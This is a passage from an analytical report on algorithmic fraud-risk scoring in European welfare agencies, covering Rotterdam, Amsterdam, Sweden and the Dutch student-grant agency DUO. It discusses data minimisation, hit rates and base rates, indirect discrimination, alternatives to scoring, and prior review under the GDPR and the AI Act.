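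A panel for Algorithm Audit, a Dutch foundation, considered 17 of Rotterdam's variables one at a time. Its five members included two academics, a city alderman and an ombudsman. *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023) classes six of the variables as usable and eleven as unusable. The table lists some of these verdicts and the apparent reasons for them.

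| Variable | Usable? | Main consideration |
|---|---|---|
| Missed an appointment without notice | Yes | Suggests that the claimant is not cooperating |
| Sharing a home with other adults who count towards the benefit rate | Yes | Directly affects the amount |
| Age | Yes | Nobody can change it, but the rules already distinguish by age |
| Low literacy | No | Makes mistakes likelier, but can stand in for ethnic origin |
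| Postcode or district | No | Can stand in for ethnic origin |
| ADHD | No | The law may forbid the use of data on mental health |
| Assertiveness | No | Depends on the caseworker's opinion |
| Sector of work experience | No | Its meaning changes with the labour market |

The panel accepted that low literacy was relevant, since people who struggle to read official letters are more likely to make mistakes in their claims. It still rejected the variable because it assumed that the city would use the score for strict and stressful checks. The panel would have been more open to the variable if the city had used it to offer help.

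The panel's advice has no legal force and goes beyond the minimum that the law requires. The panel also did not measure how much accuracy Rotterdam would have lost without the eleven variables. Its approval of age as a variable seems too generous for this model, given how few young people were in the training records.

### Why Rotterdam stopped

In April 2021, the city's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, warned in *gekleurde technologie* that the low-literacy variable could bias the results and that the city had not done enough to prevent this. The auditors could not trace how the city had made its ethical choices. The city also did not evaluate whether its algorithms worked better than older methods, so it could not show that it needed a model or the 315 variables it used.

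Within days the trade union FNV and the civil rights group Platform Burgerrechten asked the city council to stop profiling claimants until it was clear whether this could be lawful, and to help people with their paperwork instead. According to an answer to the Tweede Kamer, Rotterdam told the national government that it looked critically at whether variables were useful and non-discriminatory, but admitted that it needed to record these assessments better.

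Rotterdam changed its selection of variables four times before it suspended the model in 2021. It then tried to develop a better one. According to the Algorithm Register, it gave up because it could not rule out that the new model would use information related to nationality or origin, such as language skills. The same entry says that the old model did not process age, but the model file contradicts this.

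The city thus stopped mainly because of bias, not because it had decided that it was using too much data. But the two problems had a common cause. The city had good reasons to record how well claimants spoke Dutch, since they must learn the language or show that they are trying. It never established that a fraud score needed this information too. Because so many variables partly measured the same thing, removing the influence of origin also became very difficult.

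### When unrelated characteristics make a score illegal

A score that relies on irrelevant data may also be a form of social scoring, which the EU's AI Act has banned since February 2025. The ban covers AI systems that evaluate people over a period of time based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics. It applies if the score leads to worse treatment in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or to worse treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour.

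The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) give the example of a welfare agency that estimates the probability of fraud in household allowances from characteristics with no apparent connection to fraud, such as a spouse's nationality, an internet connection, behaviour on social platforms or performance at work. The Commission considers this prohibited, but accepts that an agency may assess the risk of fraud with lawfully collected data relevant to allocating the benefit. The guidelines also count being singled out for extra inspections as worse treatment, so an agency cannot escape the ban by arguing that a score leads only to an inspection.

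Rotterdam had stopped using its model before the ban took effect. A similar model today would risk breaching the ban, because ratings of a claimant's assertiveness resemble the Commission's example of performance at work. A city could reply that its welfare department both collected the ratings and used the score, so the context was the same. It would still have to justify treating less assertive people worse. Amnesty thinks Denmark's system probably falls under the ban, but UDK disagrees.

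The guidelines do not bind courts. The ban applies only to AI systems, and according to the Act's recitals these do not include systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. An office could therefore award points by hand for a spouse's nationality without breaking this ban, though the GDPR and discrimination law would still apply.

### Measuring what a variable adds

An agency can test whether it needs a variable by removing it, retraining the model and comparing the results. The comparison needs files that were not used for training, ideally ones that the agency drew at random and checked in full. Since an agency has a limited number of inspectors, the useful measure is how many incorrect claims they would find by checking a fixed number of the files each model scores as highest risk.

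In the following invented example, an office audited 5,000 randomly drawn files and found 1,000 incorrect. Each version of its model selects the 500 riskiest files.

| Data the model uses | Incorrect files among the 500 |
|---|---|
| All 300 variables | 180 |
| All except 50 caseworker judgements | 178 |
| All except 20 language variables | 172 |
| Only the 10 variables that determine the benefit | 165 |
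| None (random selection) | 100 |

The caseworker judgements add two correct selections out of 500, which could easily be due to chance, so the office has no evidence that it needs the judgements. The language variables may add something, but the office would have to weigh that against the risk of discrimination. The ten basic variables alone yield 65 of the 80 extra findings that the full model offers over random selection. The office would have to explain why it needs 290 more items about every claimant to get the remaining 15.

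The law does not specify how much accuracy an agency must give up to use less data. Someone who reads "necessary" strictly would reject the 290 variables. The agency could answer that 15 more findings in every 500 checks also means 15 fewer visits to people whose claims were correct. The table improves either argument by showing what the extra data achieve.

Removing variables one at a time can be misleading. If a file contains both a date of birth and the year someone left school, removing either has almost no effect on accuracy because the other supplies nearly the same information, but removing both may reduce accuracy a lot. The office should also remove whole groups of related variables, as in the table, or remove the least useful variable, retrain the model and repeat. It should also check that the loss of accuracy does not fall mainly on one group of claimants.

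A less drastic option is to keep a variable but make it less precise. Rotterdam recorded the exact number of days that people had lived at their address. A model might work just as well using only whether they had moved within the past year. *From Principle to Practice* (Staab, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for choosing such broader categories before an organisation collects its clients' full details. The method aims to preserve as much accuracy as possible while making it harder for someone who steals the data to infer private facts.

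However, leaving data out protects privacy less than one might expect. In *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning*, Ganesh, Tran, Shokri and colleagues (2024) framed the legal principle as an optimisation problem in which as much data as possible is removed while the model's performance stays close to the original. They tested whether an attacker could still identify people or reconstruct the missing data, and found that the amount of data removed did not match the privacy gained. For example, deleting Ms Visser's wages does little to protect her privacy if her rent and housing benefit together reveal roughly what she earns.

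Neither work tested a welfare model, and Rotterdam has not published a test of how its model performs with variables removed. The city's internal evaluation found that the full model was 50% better than random selection, but outsiders cannot tell whether a model with ten variables would have done as well.

Data minimisation applies as much to the number of people whose records are used as to the number of variables. France's CAF needed only 12,000 audited files to train a model that it applies to millions of households. An agency that can develop a model with a sample should not copy everyone's records into the development system. It should also consider whether it needs to score everyone every month, or only people whose circumstances have changed.

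### Testing for bias may require more data

Minimisation can make it harder to discover discrimination. An office that does not record ethnic origin cannot easily tell whether its score selects people from one ethnic group more often. This can happen even when the model leaves out origin, because other variables can act as proxies for it, as language did in Rotterdam.

The GDPR places special restrictions on the use of data on ethnic origin and health. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allows providers of high-risk AI systems to use such data to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary. They must first consider whether other data, including synthetic data, would be enough, and must delete the sensitive data after correcting the bias.

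The office often does not need to hold sensitive data itself to check a risk profile for bias. The Dutch education agency DUO used a risk profile to look for students who falsely claimed to live away from their parents. The profile did not include origin, but Algorithm Audit examined it in 2024 and found that it had selected students with a non-European migration background more often. Statistics Netherlands already had data on the origins of more than 300,000 students and supplied only group totals for the audit, so DUO did not need to learn any individual student's origin.

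Rotterdam could similarly have released totals when the journalists asked for the results of past investigations. A table of how many men and women the city had investigated, and how many of their claims were incorrect, would have identified nobody if the groups were large enough. Privacy was therefore a weak reason to withhold the totals, though it was a good reason to withhold individual files.

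### Collecting first and choosing later

Agencies object that, in practice, they cannot know which variables are useful until they have tried them, and that the main attraction of machine learning is that it can find patterns nobody expected. If an office may collect only what it already knows to be necessary, it can never discover that a new source of data works better than the old ones.

The objection is a good argument for experiments, but not for collecting everything about everyone. An office could list the variables it wants to try and explain how each could reveal an incorrect payment. It could then test them on a random sample of files, with names replaced by codes, in a system that inspectors cannot use. A few thousand files should be enough to show any pattern strong enough to justify processing millions. The office would then put only the variables that proved useful into the working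 model and delete the rest by a fixed date.

The order of the tests also matters. An agency can start with the facts it already uses to calculate the benefit and justify each addition. This fits the law better than starting with 300 variables and justifying each removal, because the agency must be able to demonstrate that it complies with data minimisation. If it starts with 300, someone will probably defend each variable it tries to remove.

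Dutch agencies have been slow to adopt such habits. In its annual report for 2023, the national regulator found that very little had changed since the childcare benefits affair. Its chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, said, "The government's hunger for data appears to have hardly been ..." (DutchNews.nl, 2024).

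## Proportionality: what a score finds and what it costs the people it flags

A score that uses only necessary data can still be disproportionate if it finds little and the checks that follow are harsh. People rarely dispute the aim of paying benefits correctly, but the score must also be suitable, meaning that it helps to achieve that aim. At a minimum, inspectors who follow it should find more incorrect claims than they would by checking the same number of people at random. The agency should not use the score if a less intrusive method would achieve about as much. The results must also be worth the burden on everyone the agency checks, including people whose claims were correct.

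The Hague court did not require the State to prove in advance that SyRI worked. But an agency that has used a score for several years has results, and unless it discloses them, it can hardly argue that the score strikes a fair balance.

### Why most flagged people may be honest

Imagine a benefit with 100,000 claimants, 2% of whom commit fraud. The agency's score flags 80% of the fraudsters, but also 10% of everyone else.

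| | Fraud | No fraud | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,600 | 9,800 | 11,400 |
| Not flagged | 400 | 88,200 | 88,600 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

Only 14% of the 11,400 flagged people have committed fraud. The score still classifies almost 90% of all claimants correctly, so the agency could truthfully describe it as 90% accurate. Both figures hold because honest claimants outnumber fraudsters by 49 to 1. The score wrongly flags a tenth of honest claimants, which is about six times as many people as the four fifths of fraudsters it correctly flags.

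The general formula uses the base rate p (here, the share of claimants who commit fraud), the share s of fraudsters whom the score flags, and the share f of other claimants whom it flags:

share of flagged people who committed fraud = sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

With a base rate of 10%, the same score would be right about 47% of the people it flags. This is one reason for agencies to start where they expect the most fraud, as they did when they used SyRI in poor districts. It also makes a good result in such a district weak evidence of how the score would perform across a whole city.

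The score in this example does help inspectors find fraud. If they checked 11,400 people at random, they would find about 228 fraudsters instead of 1,600. The agency can therefore be right that its score is seven times better than chance, even if critics are also right that six out of seven flagged people are innocent.

The agency can change these results by moving the cut-off. The table uses invented but plausible figures for the same 100,000 people.

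| Cut-off | Fraudsters flagged | Others flagged | People flagged | Of whom fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 25% | 0.5% | 990 | 51% |
| High | 50% | 2% | 2,960 | 34% |
| Middle | 80% | 10% | 11,400 | 14% |
| Low | 95% | 30% | 31,300 | 6% |

The last column gives averages for everyone flagged, so it does not show how few fraudsters are among the last people the agency adds. Lowering the cut-off from middle to low flags another 19,900 people, of whom 300 (1.5%) are fraudsters. That is lower than the 2% among all claimants, but higher than the 0.5% among the people the middle cut-off leaves unflagged. The agency should therefore know the hit rate just above its cut-off as well as the average.

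A stricter cut-off spares more people overall but also concentrates the checks on fewer groups. Cnaf's *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d’un groupe de travail du comité d’éthique* (2025), the record of a meeting on the French family benefit score, estimates that single parents would make up about half of the households checked if inspectors took the top 1% of scores, but 40 to 43% if they took the top 5%.

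### Counting fraud and honest error separately

The 98,000 people who did not commit fraud include some who made mistakes in their claims. If there are 10,000 of them and the score flags 4,000, the 11,400 flagged people consist of 1,600 fraudsters, 4,000 people who made mistakes and 5,800 whose claims were correct. The agency can report a hit rate of 14% for fraud or 49% for all incorrect claims. The higher figure may justify asking people to check their details, but not treating them as suspects.

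Sweden's social insurance agency, Försäkringskassan, used a questionable test to separate fraud from error in its benefit for parents who stay home from work with a sick child. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine* explains that caseworkers checked a random sample of applications for this benefit and found at least one wrongly paid day in 20.2% of them. The agency counted every application with two or more wrong days as fraud, although nobody had investigated the parents' intentions. By that definition, almost a quarter of the incorrect applications were fraudulent. With a cut-off of four days, the share would have been just over 6%.

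In 2022 the agency investigated 5,520 cases of suspected fraud in this benefit and referred 1,686 to the police. The next year prosecutors reported the outcome of 1,054 cases, including 166 convictions and 83 plea bargains. Intent is hard to prove, so the true amount of fraud may be higher. But the figures do little to support the agency's estimate that fraud accounts for SEK 800 million of the SEK 1.3 billion it wrongly pays to these parents each year.

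British figures also combine fraud with error and debt. In October 2026 an MP asked the Department for Work and Pensions how many claims its machine-learning models had referred for investigation, what proportion it had upheld, and how the rates differed between protected groups. The minister's reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), contained none of these figures. She said the department did not use such models to refer claims "directly" for fraud investigation, and cited a target of £14.6 billion in savings from "fraud, error and debt activity" by 2031. That total does not show how much fraud a particular score finds.

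### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair score

Amsterdam tried harder than most governments to meet these tests. Its Smart Check model scored new applications for social assistance and sent those scoring above 0.56 to an investigator. It used 15 variables, compared with 315 in Rotterdam, and none of them directly recorded gender or ethnic background. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, reject a higher share of those it investigated, and avoid bias. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how the journalists designed their own tests and the city ran them on its records, so that it could release totals without personal files.

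The city first had to decide what it meant by fair. The following figures for the original model show why that was difficult.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

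The first three rows suggest that the model was harder on non-Dutch applicants, but the last suggests it was harder on Dutch ones. The results differ because the two groups had different base rates. The table implies that the city labelled about 47% of the Dutch applications in these data as needing investigation, and about 60% of the non-Dutch ones. That difference may be real, or caseworkers may have judged non-Dutch applicants more strictly.

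When fraud rates differ between groups, an imperfect score cannot perform equally for them on every measure. Suppose the score in the earlier example flags 80% of fraudsters and 10% of honest people in each of two groups. If 2% of the first group and 4% of the second commit fraud, honest people in both groups are equally likely to be flagged, but 14% of those flagged in the first group are fraudsters, compared with 25% in the second.

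Amsterdam chose the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of unnecessary investigations evenly. It tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts re-examined the flagged ones with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. The caseworkers' own selection had been uneven in other ways. For example, they wrongly investigated women more often than men.

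The city then retrained the model with different weights for past files. Files that had needed investigation now counted for more if the person had a Western nationality and for less if the person had a non-Western one. The city did the reverse for files that had not needed investigation. This removed most of the difference between the nationalities, but widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants.

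From June to August 2023 the city tried the new model on all incoming applications. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. Since the pilot lasted only three months, some of this reversal may be due to chance.

The model also led to more investigations, with hardly any improvement in how often they uncovered a problem. This was partly because over half of the training files needed investigation, while caseworkers had normally flagged around 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher cut-off would have solved this problem, but not the new bias.

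Before the pilot, the City of Amsterdam promised in its public algorithm register to assess whether the new way of working was better for residents. The city dropped the model in November 2023. The model would have failed the suitability test even if its errors had been evenly distributed, because it did not do what the city had built it to do.

### The Swedish score for parents of sick children

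Försäkringskassan scored parents who applied for the sick-child benefit and automatically sent those with the highest scores to investigators who look for deliberate fraud. For three years it refused to give the journalists information about its models. They eventually got data from the agency's supervisory inspectorate, which had concluded in 2018 that the model did not treat people equally.

The data covered 6,129 applicants whom the agency had investigated in 2017. The model had selected 5,082 of them and the agency had drawn the other 1,047 at random. The random group made it possible to estimate how often applicants in general made mistakes, which the journalists had been unable to do in Rotterdam.

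| Groups compared | Chance of selection | Chance of selection despite a correct application | Share of selections that found a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | over 1.5 times | over 1.7 times | 0.93 times |
| Foreign and Swedish background | almost 2.5 times | 2.4 times | 1.20 times |
| Without and with a degree | 3.3 times | over 3 times | 1.19 times |
| Income below and above the median | 3.0 times | over 3 times | 1.09 times |

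The last column partly supports the agency. The model was right more often when it selected people with a foreign background, a low income or no degree than when it selected other people. The agency has no such defence for women, who made no more mistakes than men in the random sample. All four groups also made up a larger share of the people selected than of the people in the random sample who had made mistakes.

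The model selected about 0.5% of nearly a million applicants, so an honest parent's chance of being investigated was small. This limits the total burden but does not justify distributing it unequally. The journalists could not explain the differences because they did not have the model. The pattern may also have changed since 2017.

The agency did not dispute the journalists' analysis. It argued that its models were more accurate than random selection, and that being selected was not a disadvantage because a human investigator made the final decision. In the first step of the agency's own fairness test, a group passed unless the model doubled or halved the group's share or changed it by more than 30 percentage points. The journalists calculated that the model could have selected nearly four times as many women as men and still passed.

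The journalists' findings prompted the Swedish data protection authority, IMY, to open an inquiry in June 2025. Försäkringskassan stopped using the profile that summer, and IMY's *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025) closed the case in November for that reason, without deciding whether the profile had been lawful.

The agency told Computer Weekly (*Swedish welfare authority suspends 'discriminatory' AI model*) that it had withdrawn the profile to check whether it complied with the EU's AI Act. The agency had no plans to bring the profile back, because employers now sent it data on when parents were absent from work, and it expected these data to be fairly accurate. This weakens any claim that profiling parents was necessary, at least once the agency could get the absence data. A record that a mother was at work on a day she claimed for is also much better evidence of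 a wrong claim than her income or education.

Caseworkers can still treat people unfairly after an agency drops a risk score. Försäkringskassan's own review found that its caseworkers tended to assume that people with foreign-sounding names spoke poor Swedish. They wrote to these people instead of phoning, which could delay their cases. Riksrevisionen's *Etnisk diskriminering* (2026), an audit of seven Swedish agencies, found that the agencies seldom looked for such patterns unless somebody complained.

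### Indirect discrimination in Dutch student grants

The Dutch education agency DUO used a much simpler score from 2012 to 2023 to check students who received the higher grant for living away from their parents. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the score ranged from 0 to 180 and depended on type of education, age and distance from the parents' address. Vocational students, younger students and those who lived near their parents scored higher. DUO staff used the scores and written instructions to decide whom to check.

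None of the three variables records where someone comes from, but together they can indicate it. Holstege and colleagues used software that had no data on origin to divide the students of 2014 into three clusters, based on the variables and how often DUO had classed students as high risk. In one cluster, with many vocational students living near their parents, DUO had classed half as high risk, and an estimated 41% had a non-European migration background, meaning that they or a parent were born outside Europe. In another, which consisted entirely of university students, DUO had classed 3% as high risk, and an estimated 10% had a non-European migration background.

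Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) found that students with a non-European background were 2.0 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to get a high-risk score, 6.2 times as likely to be selected for a home visit, and 3.0 times as likely to get a visit that found nothing wrong.

Staff added to the disparity. Even among students with high-risk scores, they selected those with a non-European background 5.5 times as often. The auditors found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced. The instructions may have caused the difference, since they ruled out visits to student houses and treated living with relatives as a reason to visit. These results undermine Försäkringskassan's argument that a human decision-maker makes selection harmless.

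Checking one group more often can also seem to confirm that its members cheat more. Suppose two groups of 10,000 students have the same 2% rate of misuse. If inspectors visit 600 students in the first group and 200 in the second, they will find about 12 cases in the first and 4 in the second. Three quarters of the known offenders then come from the first group, although its members are no more likely to cheat. DUO's random samples were too small to show whether the real rates differed.

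A rule discriminates indirectly if it looks neutral but puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. Such a rule can still be lawful if it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means, which is close to the ordinary test of proportionality. But for racial discrimination the European Court of Human Rights requires "very weighty reasons", as Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* (2024) explains.

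DUO lacked good evidence that its criteria worked. The Dutch data protection authority found that they came from "experience and common sense", according to the compliance news service DataGuidance. The government told the Tweede Kamer that the statistical link between type of education and misuse was too weak. A stronger link alone would not have been enough, because DUO would also have had to show that it needed this criterion despite its effect on one group.

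The government apologised in March 2024 and later announced a €61 million compensation plan. In October 2024 a district court annulled the withdrawal of a student's grant because DUO had used a discriminatory profile to select the student. In November the minister announced that DUO would reverse all decisions based on the profile. A Dutch state commission has since recommended ending data-driven profiling in public services altogether, according to Cursor's *State Commission*. That goes further than proportionality requires, because a ban would also cover accurate scores with harmless consequences.

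### Alternatives to a score

Random checks give every claimant the same chance of selection. But in the example with 2% fraud, inspectors would need 80,000 random checks to find the 1,600 fraudsters they would find with 11,400 checks guided by the score. Treating claimants equally in this way would therefore mean checking far more honest people. Cnaf's working group expected a debate about random checks to be hard to avoid, partly because a score for means-tested benefits inevitably reflects people's economic situation.

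Agencies need some random checks to measure how common fraud and error are and to test whether a score does better than random selection. The sample has to be fairly large. If the true fraud rate is 2%, inspectors would find about 20 fraudsters in 1,000 checks, which is only enough to estimate the rate at between roughly 1% and 3%.

An agency could instead check the largest payments first. If a claimant receiving €1,200 a month has a 2% chance of being ineligible, the expected loss is €24 a month. For someone receiving €150 with a 10% chance, it is €15, although a score that predicts ineligibility would rank the second person higher. Checking by amount needs no information about people's habits or relationships. But large payments often go to big families and people with high care needs, so this rule could also discriminate indirectly. It would also miss small errors, even if they were common.

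Checks at application can prevent debts from building up, but they delay the first payment to people who may have no other income, and they miss later changes. The Hague judges saw too little evidence that stricter checks of this kind could replace SyRI. Such checks would not have helped Britain's tax authority find parents who moved abroad years after they first claimed child benefit.

Where the problem is misreported wages, the strongest alternative is to pre-fill forms with payroll data, which prevents mistakes without treating anyone as a suspect. Cnaf expects pre-filling to make many French checks obsolete, which would free inspectors to look for false addresses and undeclared income from online platforms. Payroll data cannot reveal either of these, or show whether a student lives at the address they gave.

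The government should compare the alternatives for the error it wants to find, though it does not have to prove that each one is useless. A sensible order would be to pre-fill what it already knows, measure the remaining errors with random checks, and consider a score only if those errors are large enough.

### When a low hit rate is acceptable

If each fraudster in the example wrongly receives €300 a month, the 1,600 whom the score flags cost the public almost €5.8 million a year, and the 400 it misses cost another €1.4 million. Undetected mistakes also harm claimants, who may later have to repay several years of benefits at once.

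The harm to the 9,800 honest people depends on what the agency does next. DUO's inspectors could visit students unannounced and question the neighbours, who would then know that someone was under suspicion. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) reports that DUO sometimes withdrew a grant or imposed a fine based on a few conversations with neighbours, and that it lost one in four of the cases students brought to court. In Sweden, the inspectorate criticised Försäkringskassan for giving too little weight to privacy, for instance during unannounced home visits. Försäkringskassan (2025) replied that it had taken targeted measures that year to improve how staff handled such visits.

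Suspending payments is harsher still for people without savings. If the agency in the example stopped payments of €1,000 a month to everyone flagged until it finished checking, a one-month delay would withhold €9.8 million from people who had not committed fraud. That would be difficult to defend with a hit rate of 14%, even if the agency eventually paid the money back.

A short letter might instead ask Ms Visser to confirm her son's wages while her payments continue, without mentioning fraud. If a reply takes ten minutes, the 9,800 honest people together spend about 1,600 hours replying, or roughly one hour for each fraudster flagged. A hit rate of 14%, or even less, seems acceptable when the burden is this small. The agency would still have to justify the harm of sending the letter three times as often to one ethnic group, but that harm would be smaller.

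The agency can also use the letter as a filter before harsher steps such as home visits. Suppose the replies clear nine in ten honest people, and a quarter of the fraudsters lie successfully. That leaves 980 honest people and 1,200 fraudsters, so 55% of home visits would be to fraudsters. The agency would miss 400 fraudsters and spare 8,820 honest people a visit.

This works only if the letter stays mild, unlike the long questionnaires that the British tax authority sent to child benefit claimants after stopping their payments. Treating silence as proof of fraud would also penalise people who were ill, had moved or could not read the letter, so the agency should try to reach anyone who doesn't reply another way before it cuts off their money.

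## Review before records are linked: who checks, and with what power

An agency learns how many innocent people a new score flags only after it has linked everyone's records. An earlier review has to assess the plan, including the files to be linked, the model and what inspectors will do with the results. The Hague District Court found that the SyRI rules provided no adequate review of this kind. Each agency judged only its own files, and the data protection authority had only general monitoring powers afterwards.

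The judges said that before the minister linked any data, an independent third party should have assessed, "in light of all the files that are linked in a project", whether the intrusion was necessary and proportionate and whether a less intrusive method would do. The risk model would have been relevant to that assessment too. The judges treated the steering group's purely advisory role as a weakness, but they did not rule that the reviewer must have a veto.

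Governments have tried several kinds of review, before and since. The table gives short answers to the questions the court's criticism raises.

| Form of review | Is the reviewer independent? | Does the reviewer see all the files and the model? | Can the reviewer say no? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment under the GDPR | No, the agency assesses its own plan | Yes, if the assessment covers the whole project | Only the agency itself can |
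| Prior consultation of the data protection authority | Yes | Yes, it can ask for whatever it needs | Yes, but many projects never reach it |
| Belgian approval of data flows | Largely, since parliament appoints the members | The data flow, but not necessarily the model | Yes |
| Ethics board | Depends on who appoints it | Depends on what the agency shows it | Usually not |
| Legality committee under the Dutch partnerships act | Doubtful | Probably | No |
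| British reviewer of bank checks | Yes, though a minister appoints the reviewer | The bank checks, but perhaps not later scoring | No, the review comes afterwards |
| Rights assessment under the EU's AI Act | No, the agency assesses its own use | Yes, but it need not justify each file | Only the agency itself can |

### Impact assessments

Article 35 of the GDPR requires an agency to write an impact assessment before it starts any processing that is likely to put people at high risk. One of the article's examples is extensive profiling that leads to significant decisions about people. The agency must describe the processing and its purpose, judge whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, identify the risks to people, and explain how it will reduce them.

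A single assessment can cover the model and all the linked files, so it can examine whether the project needs every file, given what the files reveal together. Nobody had to answer that question for SyRI. However, the agency that writes the assessment also wants the score. It must ask its data protection officer for advice but may reject it, and the GDPR does not oblige the agency to publish the assessment.

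Regulators may discover a poor assessment only after the agency has used the data, as happened with the Dutch FSV blacklist and the Italian check on politicians.

An assessment can also become outdated if an agency changes its plan after a pilot, as the British tax authority did with its child benefit checks. Article 35(11) requires a review when the risk changes, but the agency has to notice the change.

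Article 35(10) of the GDPR exempts an agency from writing a data protection impact assessment if a law regulates the specific processing and the government already assessed the impact when it made that law. Member states can still require another assessment. The Dutch State relied on this exemption for SyRI and added that the civil service had since adopted an assessment model based on the GDPR, but this did not satisfy the judges.

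The exception makes sense for a law that settles the details. If a statute lets the benefit office pre-fill every claimant's income from employers' wage reports, the processing is the same for everyone and one assessment should be enough. SyRI's law instead left the choice of neighbourhood, files and indicators to each project, so nobody could have assessed in 2013 whether a project in Capelle needed pension records.

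Article 35(1) allows one assessment for a set of similar operations with similar risks, so not every project needs a new document from scratch. Five neighbourhood projects with the same files and model could share most of an assessment, with a few pages on how each place differed.

### Asking the regulator first

If an agency's impact assessment shows that a high risk would remain despite its safeguards, Article 36 requires the agency to consult the data protection authority before it starts processing the data. The authority has eight weeks to reply, or 14 for complex cases. It can demand further information, give written advice and, if the plan would break the law, ban the processing.

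On paper this meets the Hague court's objection almost completely. But the agency itself decides whether a high risk remains. If it overestimates its safeguards, it will conclude that it doesn't need to consult anyone, so the plans that most need an outside opinion are the least likely to get one. SyRI's ministers believed that replacing names with codes, restricting access and deleting data on time made the system safe, so they would probably have decided that they didn't need to consult anyone either.

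Member states can close this gap under Article 36(5) of the GDPR, which lets them require an agency to obtain the authority's permission for processing in the public interest, including for social protection. A Dutch law could therefore have required the authority's approval for each SyRI project without conflicting with the GDPR.

Waiting for permission could delay agencies' projects, but a delay before linking does much less damage than one afterwards. In Bloemhof and Hillesluis, the partners argued about privacy only after Rotterdam had supplied the data. If they had settled this first, they could have started with fresh records, or dropped the project without linking anyone's records. A stronger objection to requiring permission is that regulators have limited staff. If they had to approve hundreds of routine exchanges, they might start to approve them without much thought.

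### Belgium's approval of each data flow

Belgium has decades of experience with this kind of approval. Its Crossroads Bank for Social Security connects the bodies that administer pensions, unemployment benefits, health insurance and other schemes. Each body keeps its own records, and the Crossroads Bank maintains a directory of which body holds a file on whom and passes on the data that another body is allowed to receive. The Crossroads Bank for Social Security's *Act of 15 January 1990 concerning the establishment and organisation* (1990) treats the social databases and the bank as one "network".

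Data may generally not leave this network without a decision from a committee. Until 2018 this was a sectoral committee for social security and health. A September 2018 law replaced it with the Information Security Committee, whose members parliament appoints. The new committee was controversial because the GDPR had just moved away from prior formalities and made organisations responsible for their own compliance.

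In a 2019 decision on banks' use of pension data, the committee (Informatieveiligheidscomité in Dutch) stated that even an organisation building an app for citizens to view their own social security data must first obtain a decision. If Ms Visser lived in Belgium, a vehicle authority and a benefit office could not exchange such data by agreement alone, as the Romanian authorities did in *Bara*.

The committee is separate from the agencies that want the data, and it can refuse a request or attach conditions. But it might not have satisfied the Hague judges, who wanted someone to consider all the files together. Belgian decisions usually concern one flow of data, from a named source to a named recipient for a stated purpose. The Comité de sécurité de l'information's *Délibération n° 21/015 du 6 juillet 2021* (2021), for example, concerns business register data that the Crossroads Bank was to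 add to a data warehouse on the labour market and social protection.

Data flows are added to a warehouse of this kind one at a time, so a committee might sensibly approve wage data in March, vehicle data in June and housing data in October without ever asking whether the combination reveals too much. It could avoid this by requiring each applicant to list everything the warehouse already contains. To judge a risk score, the committee would also need the indicators and their weights, because deciding who may receive wage data does not settle what a model may infer from them.

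Deciding on each exchange separately also takes a lot of work. The Comité de sécurité de l'information has been willing to draw up general guidelines for one class of exchanges, those involving professionals who have a person's mandate to act on their behalf. This is reasonable for routine requests that the person has agreed to. A fraud score is neither routine nor agreed to, so it would deserve its own decision.

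### Ethics boards

An ethics board can consider questions that a legal review may leave open. Algorithm Audit's panel, for example, rejected Rotterdam's low-literacy variable because of how the city would use the score. A lawyer who asked only whether the variable was relevant might have missed that problem.

That panel met after Rotterdam had suspended its model. An agency's own boards, such as the ethics committee of the French family benefit offices, can see a model while it is in use, but the agency decides what to show them and whether to follow their advice. They would have more influence if the agency had to publish that advice and explain any departure from it. Even then, they would be no substitute for an independent reviewer who can stop a project.

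### The Dutch partnerships act

In May 2020, the SyRI claimants wrote to the cabinet with concerns about a bill on data-sharing partnerships that critics nicknamed "Super SyRI". Parliament passed it four years later. The *Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden* (Staatsblad, 2024), or WGS, is meant to give certain partnerships a legal framework for processing data together for a weighty public interest, with safeguards for private life.

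The act took effect on 1 March 2025. According to the Government of the Netherlands' *Entry into effect of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act* (2024), it covers four existing partnerships, which deal mainly with organised crime, money laundering and criminal assets:

- the Care and Safety Houses, for people with complex problems that involve both crime and care
- the Regional Information and Expertise Centres, which work against organised crime
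- the Financial Expertise Centre, which protects the financial sector
- the Infobox Criminal and Unexplained Wealth, which traces assets.

None of the partnerships listed in the Data Processing by Partnerships Act exists to check benefits, so in that sense the act's nickname was misleading. The list leaves out the intervention teams that used SyRI, whose legal basis was Section 64 of the SUWI Act, which the Hague court left standing. But municipalities, which pay social assistance, take part in the Care and Safety Houses and the regional centres. Some partnerships also include companies, since the act aims to regulate sharing between public and private parties, according to ICTRecht's *What does the Data Processing by Partnerships Act mean for involved organisations?*

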